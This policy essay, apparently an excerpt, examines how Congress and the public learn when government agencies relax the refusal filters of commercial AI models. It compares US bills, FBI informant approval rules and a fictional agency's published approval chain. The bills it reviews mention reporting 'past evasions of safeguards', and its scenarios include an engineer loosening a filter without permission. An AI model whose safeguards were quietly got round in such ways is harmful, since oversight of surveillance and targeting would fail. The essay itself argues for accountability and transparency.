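| Covert action statute, in force | A finding, or a significant change to an approved action | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Before the action starts, or "timely" with reasons | The written finding | Committees can request documents, including the legal basis |
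| Slotkin's S. 4113 | A waiver for an autonomous weapon, or a substantial change to a waived one | Congress | Within 5 days afterwards | Rationale, safeguards, test results, place and duration | None beyond its ordinary powers |
| Gillibrand's S. 4656, deployments | First operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI | Armed services committees | 15 days before, or up to 48 hours after | Mission, testing, safeguards, accountable officials | A vote, but only on certain weapons |
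| Gillibrand's S. 4656, incidents | Theft, tampering, vulnerabilities or alarming model behavior | Pentagon, then armed services committees | 72 hours or 7 days for the company, then 7 days for the Pentagon | What happened, likely impact, response | None beyond its ordinary powers |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Similar incidents, plus regular disclosures | Pentagon | 72 hours or 7 days; certification at least every 90 days | Security practices, access to model files, past evasions of safeguards | None described |

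Senator Gillibrand's bill would require Congress to approve some autonomous weapons, not just be notified of them. According to her office's section-by-section summary, the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon outside the bill's listed exceptions only if both houses passed a joint resolution approving it. The approval would last three years.

### The annual defense bills

Members of Congress often try to pass such proposals through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* reports that section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must describe the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration. Slotkin's proposal would therefore strengthen an existing requirement, mainly by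 adding a personal certification from the secretary and a test against human error rates, and by making most of the notice public.

Neither the Senate nor the House version of the fiscal 2027 AI provisions requires notice when someone loosens a general-purpose model's restrictions, as Liang (2026) describes them in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text would put the directive's review process into law, ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee told the Pentagon to update the directive but gave it more freedom over how to do so. The Senate text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the bills from Gillibrand and Slotkin.

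Much of the Senate language came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text that Coons published sorts autonomous weapons into two levels of required human judgment, depending on the danger to human life if the weapon fails. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which calls for a first report to the defense committees within a year, then one every six months until six years after enactment, each with a summary of autonomous weapons. Legislators would learn from these summaries which weapons exist, but not that a chatbot had stopped refusing certain requests.

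Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate's version had already stalled on July 14, when a motion to begin debate failed 50–46, and that staff from the two committees have been negotiating a compromise since September. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still considered passage likely. But in early December, a headline in Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote* described support for the bill as "tenuous".

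The main disputes listed in November were over spending, Iran, procurement and shipbuilding, not AI, so the AI provisions could pass or fail because of unrelated arguments. Any bill not enacted by January 3, 2027, including those from Slotkin, Gillibrand and Banks, expires with this Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. He could presumably put his own AI language into next year's bill.

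### One loosened filter, day by day

Suppose an intelligence unit in the Defense Department uses a commercial model with a filter that blocks requests to compile a named person's movements and contacts. The filter hinders the unit's work following militia leaders abroad. On day 0, an under secretary approves loosening it for the unit's requests about foreigners outside the United States. The developer's engineers make the change on day 1. On day 40, commanders start using the unit's profiles to choose targets for air strikes. On day 90, the under secretary extends the change to people inside the United States, and the unit begins tracking several American residents.

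The table assumes that every bill has become law.

| Day | Covert action statute | Slotkin's S. 4113 | Gillibrand's S. 4656 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1: filter loosened for foreigners abroad | No finding, because the purpose is collection | No notice | No notice, unless the secretary has designated this kind of analysis | The company may have to update its file at the Pentagon |
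| 40: profiles support air strikes | No finding for ordinary military strikes | No notice, because people choose the targets | Notice by day 25, or by day 42 in extraordinary circumstances, if this is the first deployment in its category | Nothing new |
| 90: unit tracks US residents | No finding; a prompt report if the tracking is illegal | Banned without an individualized legal basis, with no waiver and no notice | Banned with exceptions; if one applies, notice by day 75 for a new category | A 90-day certification falls due |

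Congress may have heard nothing through day 39. The intelligence committees could learn of the change under the president's general duty to keep them informed, but only if someone in the executive branch considered one filter setting significant. An official who saw it as a software adjustment would have no reason to mention it.

Gillibrand's bill does the most on day 40, although much depends on how the word "category" is read. If the Pentagon had told the committees the previous year that it was deploying AI to support lethal targeting, it could argue that the militia profiles belong to a category the committees already know about. The approving official would still have to be satisfied with the testing and legal review of this application, but the committees might not hear of it until the next annual briefing, and then only if officials chose to raise it. The notice would go to the armed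 services committees even if the unit belonged to the NSA, and the bill does not entitle the intelligence committees to receive it.

On day 90, Slotkin's ban gives the residents more protection on paper than notice would, since no official can waive it. But the unit's lawyers would decide whether it had an individualized legal basis for each person. If they decided that it did, the department wouldn't have to tell anyone outside it, even if the lawyers were wrong.

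Suppose instead that one of the developer's engineers loosened the filter without permission on day 1, and the company noticed the same day. Gillibrand's bill would give the company 72 hours, until day 4, to report the tampering, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The committees would know by day 11, but they might never hear about the same change if an under secretary had approved it.

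Legislators hear about a loosened filter only when the change bypassed the approval process. That makes sense for a provision about security incidents, which Gillibrand wrote to catch theft, sabotage and malfunction, but it does little for a citizen who worries about the people with permission to loosen filters.

### Why the triggers miss settings

The rules that come closest to covering a changed AI setting apply only to activities or systems Congress has already singled out. If the CIA relaxed an AI system's limits during a covert action and this put lives at risk, the president would probably have to notify the committees of a significant change. Slotkin's clause on modified algorithms would cover a retrained targeting model, and perhaps rewritten standing instructions, but only in an autonomous weapon that already has a waiver. It would not cover changes to the same model when used to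 summarize intercepted calls in an office, because that use has no waiver.

In other areas, drafters have required notice to legislators of a banned use or a new weapon. Both are easy to recognize, and an official who wants to do something the law bans must first get a waiver, which can be sent to legislators. Relaxing an AI restriction may leave no such document. An "any lawful use" clause makes one even less likely, because the contract already permits everything the law allows and no one needs a waiver to loosen a filter.

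Casey's 1986 addendum suggests a better trigger, because it depended on whether something was happening for the first time, not on the rank of whoever approved it. An AI version could apply the first time a system used by an agency can do something its settings previously blocked. But developers adjust filters constantly, often to correct mistaken refusals, and a service as large as GenAI.mil could produce so many changes that a committee notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices.

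Limiting the trigger to a few subjects, such as choosing targets or profiling people in the United States, would make the number manageable. The agency would then have to decide whether a change falls under one of those subjects, and would have some reason to decide that it doesn't. Gillibrand's list of high-consequence uses has the same weakness, but less than the word "significant" in the covert action statute does, because she names most of the uses herself.

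### When few people hear, or hear late

If only eight people are notified, none of them may be able to judge the notice. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers described the limited notices of one earlier period as oral, often cursory, and confined to committee chairs and ranking members with one or two senior staff. Its 2018 edition, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, describes some notifications as briefings with no written record and no note-taking. The statute now prevents some of this by requiring covert action findings to be provided in writing, but briefings on other intelligence activities can still be cursory.

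Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received such a briefing in 2003 about the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he could not evaluate what he had heard, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult staff or counsel. The program continued, and after the New York Times revealed it in December 2005, the administration defended itself by pointing out that it had briefed congressional leaders many times.

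Relaxing an AI system's restrictions would put a legislator in much the same position. To know whether a lower refusal rate matters, she would need help from someone who understands the tests, the filter and the unit's mission. A vague notice that she could discuss with a technical adviser might be more useful to her than a complete one she had to read alone. Limited notice is also politically risky, because the executive can later cite it as a sign that Congress agreed.

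Limited notice still has some uses. The eight always include leaders of both parties, so at least a few will usually have a reason to object. Telling the remaining committee members that a restricted finding exists also makes the secret shallower in Pozen's sense, since they know there is something to ask about. The 180-day review forces someone in the White House to defend the restriction again, perhaps after the emergency has passed.

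The effect of late notice depends on how long the relaxation lasts. If the defense secretary waives a ban for a year and tells Congress on day 5, legislators have 360 days to object. If he loosens a filter for a single weekend of strikes, Congress would hear about it after they end. A late report could still lead to an inquiry, and an official who knows the report is coming may be more careful, but neither would help the people near the targets much.

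Whether a notice is classified affects who can respond to it besides the members who receive it. Slotkin's unclassified notice would let reporters, lawyers and voters read at least the rationale and expected duration. Gillibrand's bill does not say what form the deployment notice must take, and officials would probably classify anything about targeting or cyber operations. A member who receives a classified notice can question officials in a closed hearing, draft legislation, or try to cut funding. A funding cut would have legal force, since intelligence agencies may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied it. But the appropriations process is slow, and the member would have to persuade colleagues who may not have seen the notice.

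Committees may also find it harder to check what an agency has told them. In November, President Trump directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House on requests from Congress for information about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If a committee received notice of a relaxation and asked the developer what its engineers had changed, the answer could now pass through the White House first. An agency's notice would be much easier to trust if the developer could send the committee its own account of the change.

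However, control of the committees is about to change. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said his members' first priority will be oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts with private companies. A committee run by the president's opponents will probably ask more questions about the same notice than the 2026 committee would have.

### Speed and command

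The executive's most practical objection is that there is no time in war to notify Congress first. An officer whose system refuses an urgent, lawful request can't be expected to wait 15 days. But Gillibrand's 15-day rule applies once for each category of AI use, so it would seldom delay an officer in the field, and in extraordinary circumstances the department could notify Congress 48 hours after deployment. The covert action statute likewise allows an emergency decision before the written finding.

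The objection gets stronger if Congress extends the notice requirement to individual settings. Waiting 15 days before every relaxation would make some systems useless in a crisis, and officers would find ways around the rule. A more workable rule would require advance notice for a short list of dangerous changes and notice within a few days afterward for a longer list. Officials could then correct a mistaken refusal immediately and report the change later, if they had to report it at all.

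Presidents have also argued that the Constitution lets them withhold notice in rare cases. George H. W. Bush told the Senate intelligence committee in 1989 that if he did not give notice in advance, he expected to give it within a few days, and that he would base any longer delay on his constitutional powers. Congress left "timely" undefined in 1991, so the disagreement remained unresolved. A president who took the same view of AI relaxations could accept the deadlines in these bills but claim a constitutional right to miss them in rare cases.

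Command authority is a weaker objection to notice than to a developer's veto, because notice leaves the decision with the commander. Notice may still affect that decision. Gillibrand's notice must identify the accountable decision-makers and operators, and an officer who expects his name to reach a committee may hesitate to request a change his unit legitimately needs. Naming the approving office instead would probably keep most of the accountability without putting a junior operator's name in the file.

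Gillibrand's requirement that Congress approve certain autonomous weapons is harder to reconcile with command authority, since a weapon the military wanted could go unused while the Senate debated other matters. She chose a joint resolution for constitutional as well as political reasons. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can override executive decisions only by passing legislation through both houses and presenting it to the president. A law could therefore require an agency to tell the armed services committees before it loosens a filter, but it could not give those committees a binding vote on the change.

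## What a published approval chain would contain

The US government already publishes the approval chain for one kind of secret exception. The FBI sometimes permits informants to commit crimes, officially called "otherwise illegal activity", to keep their cover or gather evidence. The Attorney General's guidelines on informants set out who may give that permission. *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines*, a memo by Laycock, who ran the FBI's intelligence branch at the time, explains the changes that Attorney General William Barr approved in December 2020. The Justice Department's website carries the memo and the amended guidelines, although the memo is still marked "for official use only".

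When an official permits an informant to break a rule or relaxes an AI system's restrictions, the exception serves a limited purpose, and revealing it could ruin an operation. Exposure is usually more dangerous in informant cases, because the informant might be killed. An agency that considers its AI approval chain too sensitive to publish would therefore have to explain why the FBI's approval chain for informants is not.

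### Ten items and the reasons for them

The other rules in the chain all depend on a list of the kinds of settings officials may relax, sorted by how much harm a mistake could do. The FBI guidelines sort crimes into two tiers. Tier 1 covers those that risk violence by other people, corruption by senior officials, very large drug deals or very large financial losses. Tier 2 covers everything else. Gizmodo's *FBI Informants Committed Over 9,000 Crimes in Early Trump Years* points out that this can include trafficking in any amount of cocaine under 450 kilos. Readers can work this out only because the guidelines define the tiers. If an AI agency promised extra scrutiny for "major" relaxations without defining them, the public would learn little about which ones would get it.

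The same list should include the settings that nobody may relax. The FBI may never authorize an informant to take part in violence, except in self-defense, or to collect information by means that would be illegal for an agent, such as a break-in. When Britain was preparing its law on informants' crimes, a parliamentary committee asked for a ban, modeled on a Canadian statute, on authorizing serious offenses. The UK Government (2021) replied that the bill did not give agencies unlimited power to authorize crimes, and Parliament passed it without the ban. Ministers had argued that gangs would use a list of banned crimes to test suspected informants.

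That objection is serious for informants, because a gang leader can test a recruit by ordering him to commit a crime on the list, though the Justice Department evidently thought the risk acceptable. The people an AI system watches usually can't test it this way. A smuggler who knew that an agency never profiled people outside an investigation might take more care to stay out of one, but that seems a modest drawback.

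The agency should also publish which job titles may ask for a relaxation. Limiting who can ask keeps requests inside a process that leaves a record, so an analyst can't phone one of the developer's engineers. The FBI guidelines are weakest here. They set no minimum rank for the person who asks, and since 2020 they have let task force officers, often local police on loan to the bureau, handle informants. For AI, the list should also name the agencies that may ask. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would bar an agency from sharing a company's AI with any government body outside the contract without first notifying the company. Without such a clause, a request could come from an office the developer has never dealt with.

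The approvers' titles are of little use without the rule on delegation. The special agent in charge of an FBI field office can authorize a Tier 2 crime alone, while a Tier 1 crime also needs the approval of a chief federal prosecutor, such as a US attorney. But both officials may designate supervisors in their offices to decide for them. The FBI director may also give the special agent's powers to headquarters officials, and since 2020 those officials need not be agents. A reader who saw only the titles would think the FBI requires more senior approval than it does.

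Some subjects justify requiring approval from more senior officials. In his letter approving the 2020 changes, Barr added that an assistant attorney general and either the attorney general or the deputy attorney general must approve using an informant to target a federal elected official or campaign when investigating political activities. An AI agency could require similarly senior approval for relaxations that affect candidates or journalists.

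A published chain would also state whether the developer can refuse a relaxation, by contract or by technical control, and who at the company may do so. The federal prosecutor has a comparable role in Tier 1 cases, as someone outside the FBI who can refuse. However, the prosecutor and the FBI director both answer to the attorney general, while the head of an AI company does not.

Relaxations also need an end date and a rule on renewal, because a temporary exception that nobody has to revisit becomes the normal setting. FBI authorizations last up to 90 days, or up to a year for Tier 1 crimes in national security cases. Officials must repeat the whole procedure to renew an authorization or to expand it "in any material way". The rule on expansion may matter more for AI than the time limit. Under such a rule, an agency that had loosened a filter for requests about foreigners abroad would need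 a new written justification to include people in the United States, even if the same official signed it.

The chain should include an emergency route, since officials in a hurry will ignore a chain without one. When a "highly significant and unanticipated" opportunity would otherwise be lost, the special agent and the prosecutor may authorize a Tier 1 crime orally. They have 72 hours to complete the paperwork, "or as soon as practicable", which weakens the deadline considerably. An agency that operates its own AI filters could avoid this problem by setting them to switch back on after 72 hours unless someone has entered a written approval.

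The rule on who is told of a relaxation, and when, should state its exceptions. The FBI must tell prosecutors about various matters involving informants, but the director may withhold a notification for sensitive national security reasons if the deputy attorney general agrees in writing. The public therefore knows that notice can be withheld and which two offices must agree, though it can't know when this happens. The guidelines do not provide for telling Congress about individual authorizations.

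The agency should also publish who audits relaxations and how the auditor chooses cases. The FBI's rules on informants have a useful method. Each quarter, a committee of FBI officials and prosecutors reviews at least 60 informants whom the bureau has not vetted in the past year. A random number generator picks them in equal numbers from four levels of risk. Members see the relevant files but not the informant's identity, unless the chair finds compelling reasons to reveal it. The committee decides whether the FBI should keep using the informant, which is a broader question than whether a particular crime was justified, but the sampling would work just as well for relaxed filters. Random selection matters because an agency that picked its own cases would probably avoid the troubling ones.

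Published rules also give outside auditors a standard to check agencies against. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, compared the informant policies of agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments with the guidelines, provision by provision. GAO had less specific rules to use for military AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit of ten Pentagon AI projects. The auditors surveyed one official per project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The standard was a 2021 memo with six general tenets, which the official who led the review described as something short of a department instruction. The division that helps staff apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts, so it would not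 have the staff to audit relaxations if an approval chain gave it that job.

Yearly counts would show whether relaxations are rare. The FBI must report to two assistant attorneys general how many times each field office authorized otherwise illegal activity, a requirement that dates to at least 2006, according to Gizmodo. The Justice Department does not release the totals on its own, but reporters have obtained them through records requests. USA Today got the 2011 report this way, but the report did not list the kinds of crime agents had authorized, according to Security Magazine's *FBI Allowed Informants to Commit 5,600 Crimes in 2011*. From 2012 to 2018, the yearly total was usually between 4,700 and 6,000.

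In every year except 2016, the government has blacked out the number of Tier 1 authorizations, which cover serious crimes, and released only the combined total for both tiers. In 2016, the FBI reported 381 authorizations. That figure alone might have reassured a reader, but Gizmodo had the earlier totals and asked about it, and the FBI admitted that it had left out one of the two tiers. The missing tier was probably Tier 2, so the mistake seems to have produced the only public estimate of how often the FBI authorizes serious crimes.

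These totals count authorizations, although Gizmodo calls them crimes, and a single authorization can cover several offenses. A count of AI relaxations would understate the activity much more, because one loosened filter can affect millions of requests. The count should therefore include how many users or requests each relaxation affected, even if only inspectors see that figure.

The last item is a dated log of changes to the chain. Without one, an agency could make approval easier and then relax whatever it liked, while following the rules in force at each step. Laycock's memo is close to what such a log should be. It lists eleven changes and usually gives a reason, though sometimes only a phrase such as "greater flexibility". One change replaced the routine review of long-serving informants with the random samples. Because the memo records this, readers can judge whether it was an improvement.

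### Three levels of access

The public needs less detail than inspectors do. Under the division used here, the public gets whatever stays the same from one case to the next, while legislators and inspectors also get the individual cases. The agency keeps technical detail that would help someone defeat a filter or identify a source. It need not send this to inspectors routinely, but they should be able to request it.

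The example below is version 3, dated January 10, 2028, of the approval chain for a fictional Harbor Inspection Agency. The agency uses a commercial language model to read shipping papers and suggest containers to search.

| Item | Public | Legislators and inspectors | Agency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settings | Class A: refusals to discuss smuggling methods. Class B: refusals to combine records on a named suspect. Never: profiling people who are not under investigation | Which systems each class covers | Filter thresholds, text of instructions |
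| 2. Who may ask | Division directors of this agency only | Each request and its reasons | Names of the analysts involved |
| 3. Who approves | Class A: Chief AI Officer, who may delegate to one deputy. Class B: deputy administrator, no delegation | Each signed decision, including refusals | Identities of informants cited in the file |
| 4. Developer's role | Runs the filter and may refuse Class B; its head of safeguards decides | Full contract terms | Engineers' names, login procedures |
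| 5. Duration | Class A: 12 months. Class B: 90 days. Renewing or widening needs a new approval | Start and end date of each relaxation | Steps for restoring the filter |
| 6. Emergency route | Deputy administrator may approve orally; filter returns after 72 hours without a written approval | Record of each emergency approval | Live details of the operation |
| 7. Notice | Class B: inspector general within 3 days, two congressional committees within 15 | The notices | Nothing further |
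| 8. Audit | Inspector general reviews 5 relaxations a quarter, chosen at random, and publishes a summary | Full findings | Nothing further |
| 9. Counts, 2027 | Class A: 30 approved, 8 refused. Class B: fewer than 5 approved. Emergencies: fewer than 5 | Exact numbers, with users and requests affected | Breakdown by operation |
| 10. Changes | Mar 1, 2027: first version. Sep 14, 2027: Class B approval moved from Chief AI Officer to deputy administrator after an audit. Jan 10, 2028: emergency limit cut from 7 days to 72 hours | Drafts and written objections | Nothing further |

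A smuggler who reads the public column learns that the agency uses AI on shipping papers and can sometimes have it examine a suspect more closely, but not whether he is a suspect himself. The Class B count is probably the most sensitive entry, because in a small agency a jump from zero to one could tip off somebody who already suspects an investigation. Writing "fewer than 5" hides the jump and still gives the public more information than the FBI's blacked-out Tier 1 totals do.

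Naming the deputy administrator gives a hostile intelligence service little, since most senior titles are already on organization charts, but the names of junior staff should be left out. A unit whose existence is secret couldn't publish its own chain, but its parent department could publish one chain for all its units without saying which ones use AI.

### How the companies and the Pentagon compare

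The next table scores what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon have made public about relaxing AI restrictions for government users. An item scores 2 if an official text answers it, 1 if an official text answers only part of it or covers only some cases, and 0 if no known official text addresses it. Leaks and court rulings don't count, because the organization did not choose to publish them, but the Pentagon gets credit for laws that bind it. The table includes the FBI's informant rules for comparison, treating the federal prosecutor as the equivalent of the developer.

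| Item | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Pentagon | FBI informant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Who may ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Who approves, and delegation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Developer's role | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5. Duration and renewal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6. Emergency route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7. Notice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Audit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
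| 9. Yearly counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10. Log of changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 20 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

OpenAI earns its points for its blog post on the February deal, in which it published a short contract extract and claimed to run its own filters. Anthropic earns one point each for publishing one example of an exception and the bans that remain, for saying that exceptions depend on its own judgment, and for keeping old versions of its usage policy online. Google scores nothing because the public knows about its April agreement only from a news report.

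At the Pentagon, Hegseth's January memorandum on lawful-use terms partly covers the items on settings and the developer's role. Directive 3000.09 and the law requiring notice of its waivers partly cover the items on approvers and notice, but neither applies when someone loosens a chatbot's filter.

Another scorer might change each column by a point or two, but not enough to close the gap with the FBI. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, since a company may not know which official inside an agency approved a request or whether anyone told Congress. The agencies know both, and they know more and more about the models they buy.

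### What vendors now tell the buyer

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), OMB's memorandum M-26-04, carries out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every language model vendor for its acceptable use policy, the model's documentation, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break these principles. Most large developers already publish the first three.

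An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, the types of output that filters restrict, and any filters or extra training that a reseller has added. The first item of a published chain would need nearly the same information. An agency could find most relaxations by asking for the list of restricted outputs when it buys a model and again a year later, then comparing the two. Vought, the OMB director, suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, but doesn't require them to do so.

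An agency may choose to ask what a vendor changed to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A vendor might therefore have to list changes made for the European Union or California, but no question covers changes made at another federal agency's request.

The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that it contains three templates, which are a form for choosing how much information to demand, wording for solicitations, and wording for contracts. Officials may ask about content moderation, safeguards and other controls on a model's output, according to MeriTalk, and a contractor that receives written notice of an apparent violation has 15 business days to respond. Components may adapt the wording to each purchase. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could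 Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a concern that officials could apply such broad language unevenly and that it might deter smaller contractors.

Almost none of this reaches the public. Vought does not require agencies to publish what vendors send them, and his memorandum exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Pentagon's templates are public, so outsiders can see what the department may ask vendors but not what the vendors answered. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) likewise published its instructions to contracting officers, which also cover the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. A reporter could request the answers under the Freedom of Information Act, but vendors would probably claim commercial confidentiality, one of the grounds on which the government redacted parts of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

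The buyer's information may also be limited. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and must do so before extending them. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

A separate clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many civilian agencies, took effect on October 19. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), vendors must notify the buyer of changes to the model, and a contractor that resells someone else's model remains responsible even though it doesn't control the changes. Here too, the notices go to the agency, but GSA published drafts of its AI terms for comment. An early version would have required models to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". By August the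 agency had dropped that requirement, as EPIC (2026) and three other groups noted in a second round of comments. The groups may not have caused the change, but they could argue about the wording only because GSA published it before it took effect.

### Publication by the developer, the agency or the legislature

A developer can see across all its customers, so it could publish how many government users have exceptions, which bans it has ever lifted and who at the company decides. But nothing obliges it to publish any of this, and it can edit the page whenever it likes. It may also have promised an agency confidentiality, and it can't see what happens on an air-gapped network. A company's page would be most useful as a check on the agency's, because if an agency reported two relaxations in a year and its supplier reported nine, somebody would have to explain the difference.

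The agency is well placed to write most of the ten items because it knows who asked, who approved and why. A directive binds its staff, and an inspector general can hold them to it. But the agency's head can usually rewrite the directive, and people outside the agency generally can't sue over a breach. Homeland Security's new directive, for example, makes public that the Chief AI Officer may waive the department's bans, but the department is free to change that rule next month.

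Legislators know the least about any particular system, but their rules are the hardest to ignore. The case of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, shows what legislation can add. MI5 had long let its agents take part in crimes under an internal policy. For several years a senior judge reviewed the policy under a secret direction from the prime minister, so the public knew neither who could approve such crimes nor that anyone was checking. The government published the direction in March 2018, after campaign groups had gone to court in what became known as the Third Direction case. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled in December 2019 by three votes to two that MI5 had an implied power to run the policy, and the Court of Appeal agreed in March 2021.

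By then ministers had decided not to rely on an implied power. They introduced a bill in September 2020 and planned to get it through the House of Commons in three weeks, according to several human rights groups' evidence to a parliamentary committee, published by CAJ (2020), a Belfast group involved in the lawsuit. The resulting *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* lets designated officials grant "criminal conduct authorisations". Section 4 of the Act deals with which public bodies qualify, and *The Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Criminal Conduct Authorisations) (Amendment) Order 2021* lists the offices and ranks in each body whose holders may sign.

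According to Slaughter and May's *Financial Crime*, an authorization must be necessary on one of a few listed grounds and proportionate to its aim, and the power covers regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority as well as police and intelligence agencies. Under section 6, the approving body must notify a Judicial Commissioner within seven days. Judicial Commissioners are senior judges who check the use of investigatory powers. The government's *Revised CHIS Code of Practice* (2022) requires higher-ranking approval in sensitive cases, such as when the informant is a child.

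So within about three and a half years of the direction's release, anyone could look up which ranks may approve a crime by an MI5 agent or a police informant, while the authorizations stayed secret. Parliament's approach is worth copying for AI. It set the power and the checks in an act, and left the ranks to an order that ministers must publish but can update without a new act.

The British case also shows a risk of having Congress put AI approval chains into law. Under MI5's old policy, permission gave an agent no immunity from prosecution. The 2021 Act makes conduct within a valid authorization lawful. The same Act made the approvers public, and the human rights groups opposed it largely because it gave them this much stronger power. A US statute could avoid this by requiring agencies to publish the ten items and stating that approving a relaxation does not make otherwise unlawful conduct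 lawful.

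## How the real chain can depart from the published one

A published approval chain lists who should approve a relaxation, but officials may not follow it. In March 2004, senior US officials bypassed an approver who had refused.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept, without court orders, communications entering or leaving the United States. He renewed the authorization periodically, and the attorney general certified it each time "as to form and legality". The *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by inspectors general from five agencies, describes what happened next.

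Until 2003, a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the surveillance program's legal opinions. His successors concluded that he had described some of its activities inaccurately. He had also left out a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law that normally requires a court order for such surveillance. That provision lets the government intercept communications without an order for 15 days after Congress declares war.

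On March 4, 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft agreed with his deputy, James Comey, that the program had potential legal problems. Ashcroft fell severely ill the same day, and Comey became acting attorney general. Comey would not certify the next renewal unless the White House changed certain activities.

On March 10, White House officials briefed eight congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. That evening the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the authorization to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft repeated Comey's concerns, said he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. The next day Bush signed the renewal anyway, with a certification from Gonzales instead of the attorney general, who had certified every earlier one.

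Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12, and on March 17 he decided to modify some of the activities and end others. According to the digital rights group EFF's summary of a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general, on March 19 Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave the agency a week to stop. At least some of the disputed activity therefore seems to have continued for up to two weeks on Gonzales's signature.

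If the government had published a rule in 2001 that the attorney general must certify every renewal, NSA staff would have had a clear sign that something was wrong, because their director, Michael Hayden, had treated Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. The public would not have known, because the authorization was secret and, unlike Giordano's wiretap papers, did not go to a defendant's lawyers. Bush could also have rewritten the rule that morning. On March 16, Gonzales told Comey in a letter that the president had "addressed definitively" the legal question for the whole executive branch.

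Publication would probably have mattered more in 2001 than in 2004. A published chain for surveillance without court orders would have revealed that the president claimed a power to bypass FISA, which the public did not learn until December 2005. Congress and the courts could have argued about that power four years earlier. For this reason, Bush might have refused to publish the chain.

### Four ways practice can drift

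Most departures will be mundane. An analyst who wants a filter loosened may ask the developer's engineer at the next desk, who makes the change and records it as a bug fix. This would violate the published rule on who may ask, but the rule would not reveal it. The yearly counts would miss it, and so would a random audit, because auditors sample only from changes recorded as relaxations. The best chance of discovery is for someone to compare the developer's own record of changes with the agency's.

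Approval can also move down the hierarchy. A deputy administrator who may not delegate might let her chief of staff sign for her on busy days, as Lindenbaum did for Mitchell. An inspector could catch this by checking signatures against her travel schedule, but the public could not. If she signs everything herself without reading it, no rule on delegation will help, but the yearly count might reveal the problem. An official who approved 2,000 relaxations in a year and refused none would have made about eight decisions every working day, which leaves little time to study any of them.

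An emergency route becomes routine when it is easier to use than the ordinary procedure. President Bush's warrantless surveillance program began as a response to the September 11 attacks, and he kept renewing it until the last authorization expired on February 1, 2007. With a 72-hour limit on emergency relaxations, an agency could keep a filter off for a year by approving 122 emergencies in a row. A published count would reveal this unless the agency treated them as one long emergency and reported "fewer than 5". Publishing the total number of days under emergency approval would reveal it in either case.

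Officials can also change the chain without announcing it. The Department of Homeland Security "quietly issued" its revised AI directive in September, according to MeriTalk. The revision lets the Chief AI Officer waive prohibitions and narrows the rule on human oversight. The January 2025 version required oversight for AI that affects safety or rights and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions, while the new one requires it only for high-impact uses. MeriTalk could compare the versions because it had both texts. A dated log of changes would let every reader do the same, but only if the agency keeps publishing the new versions.

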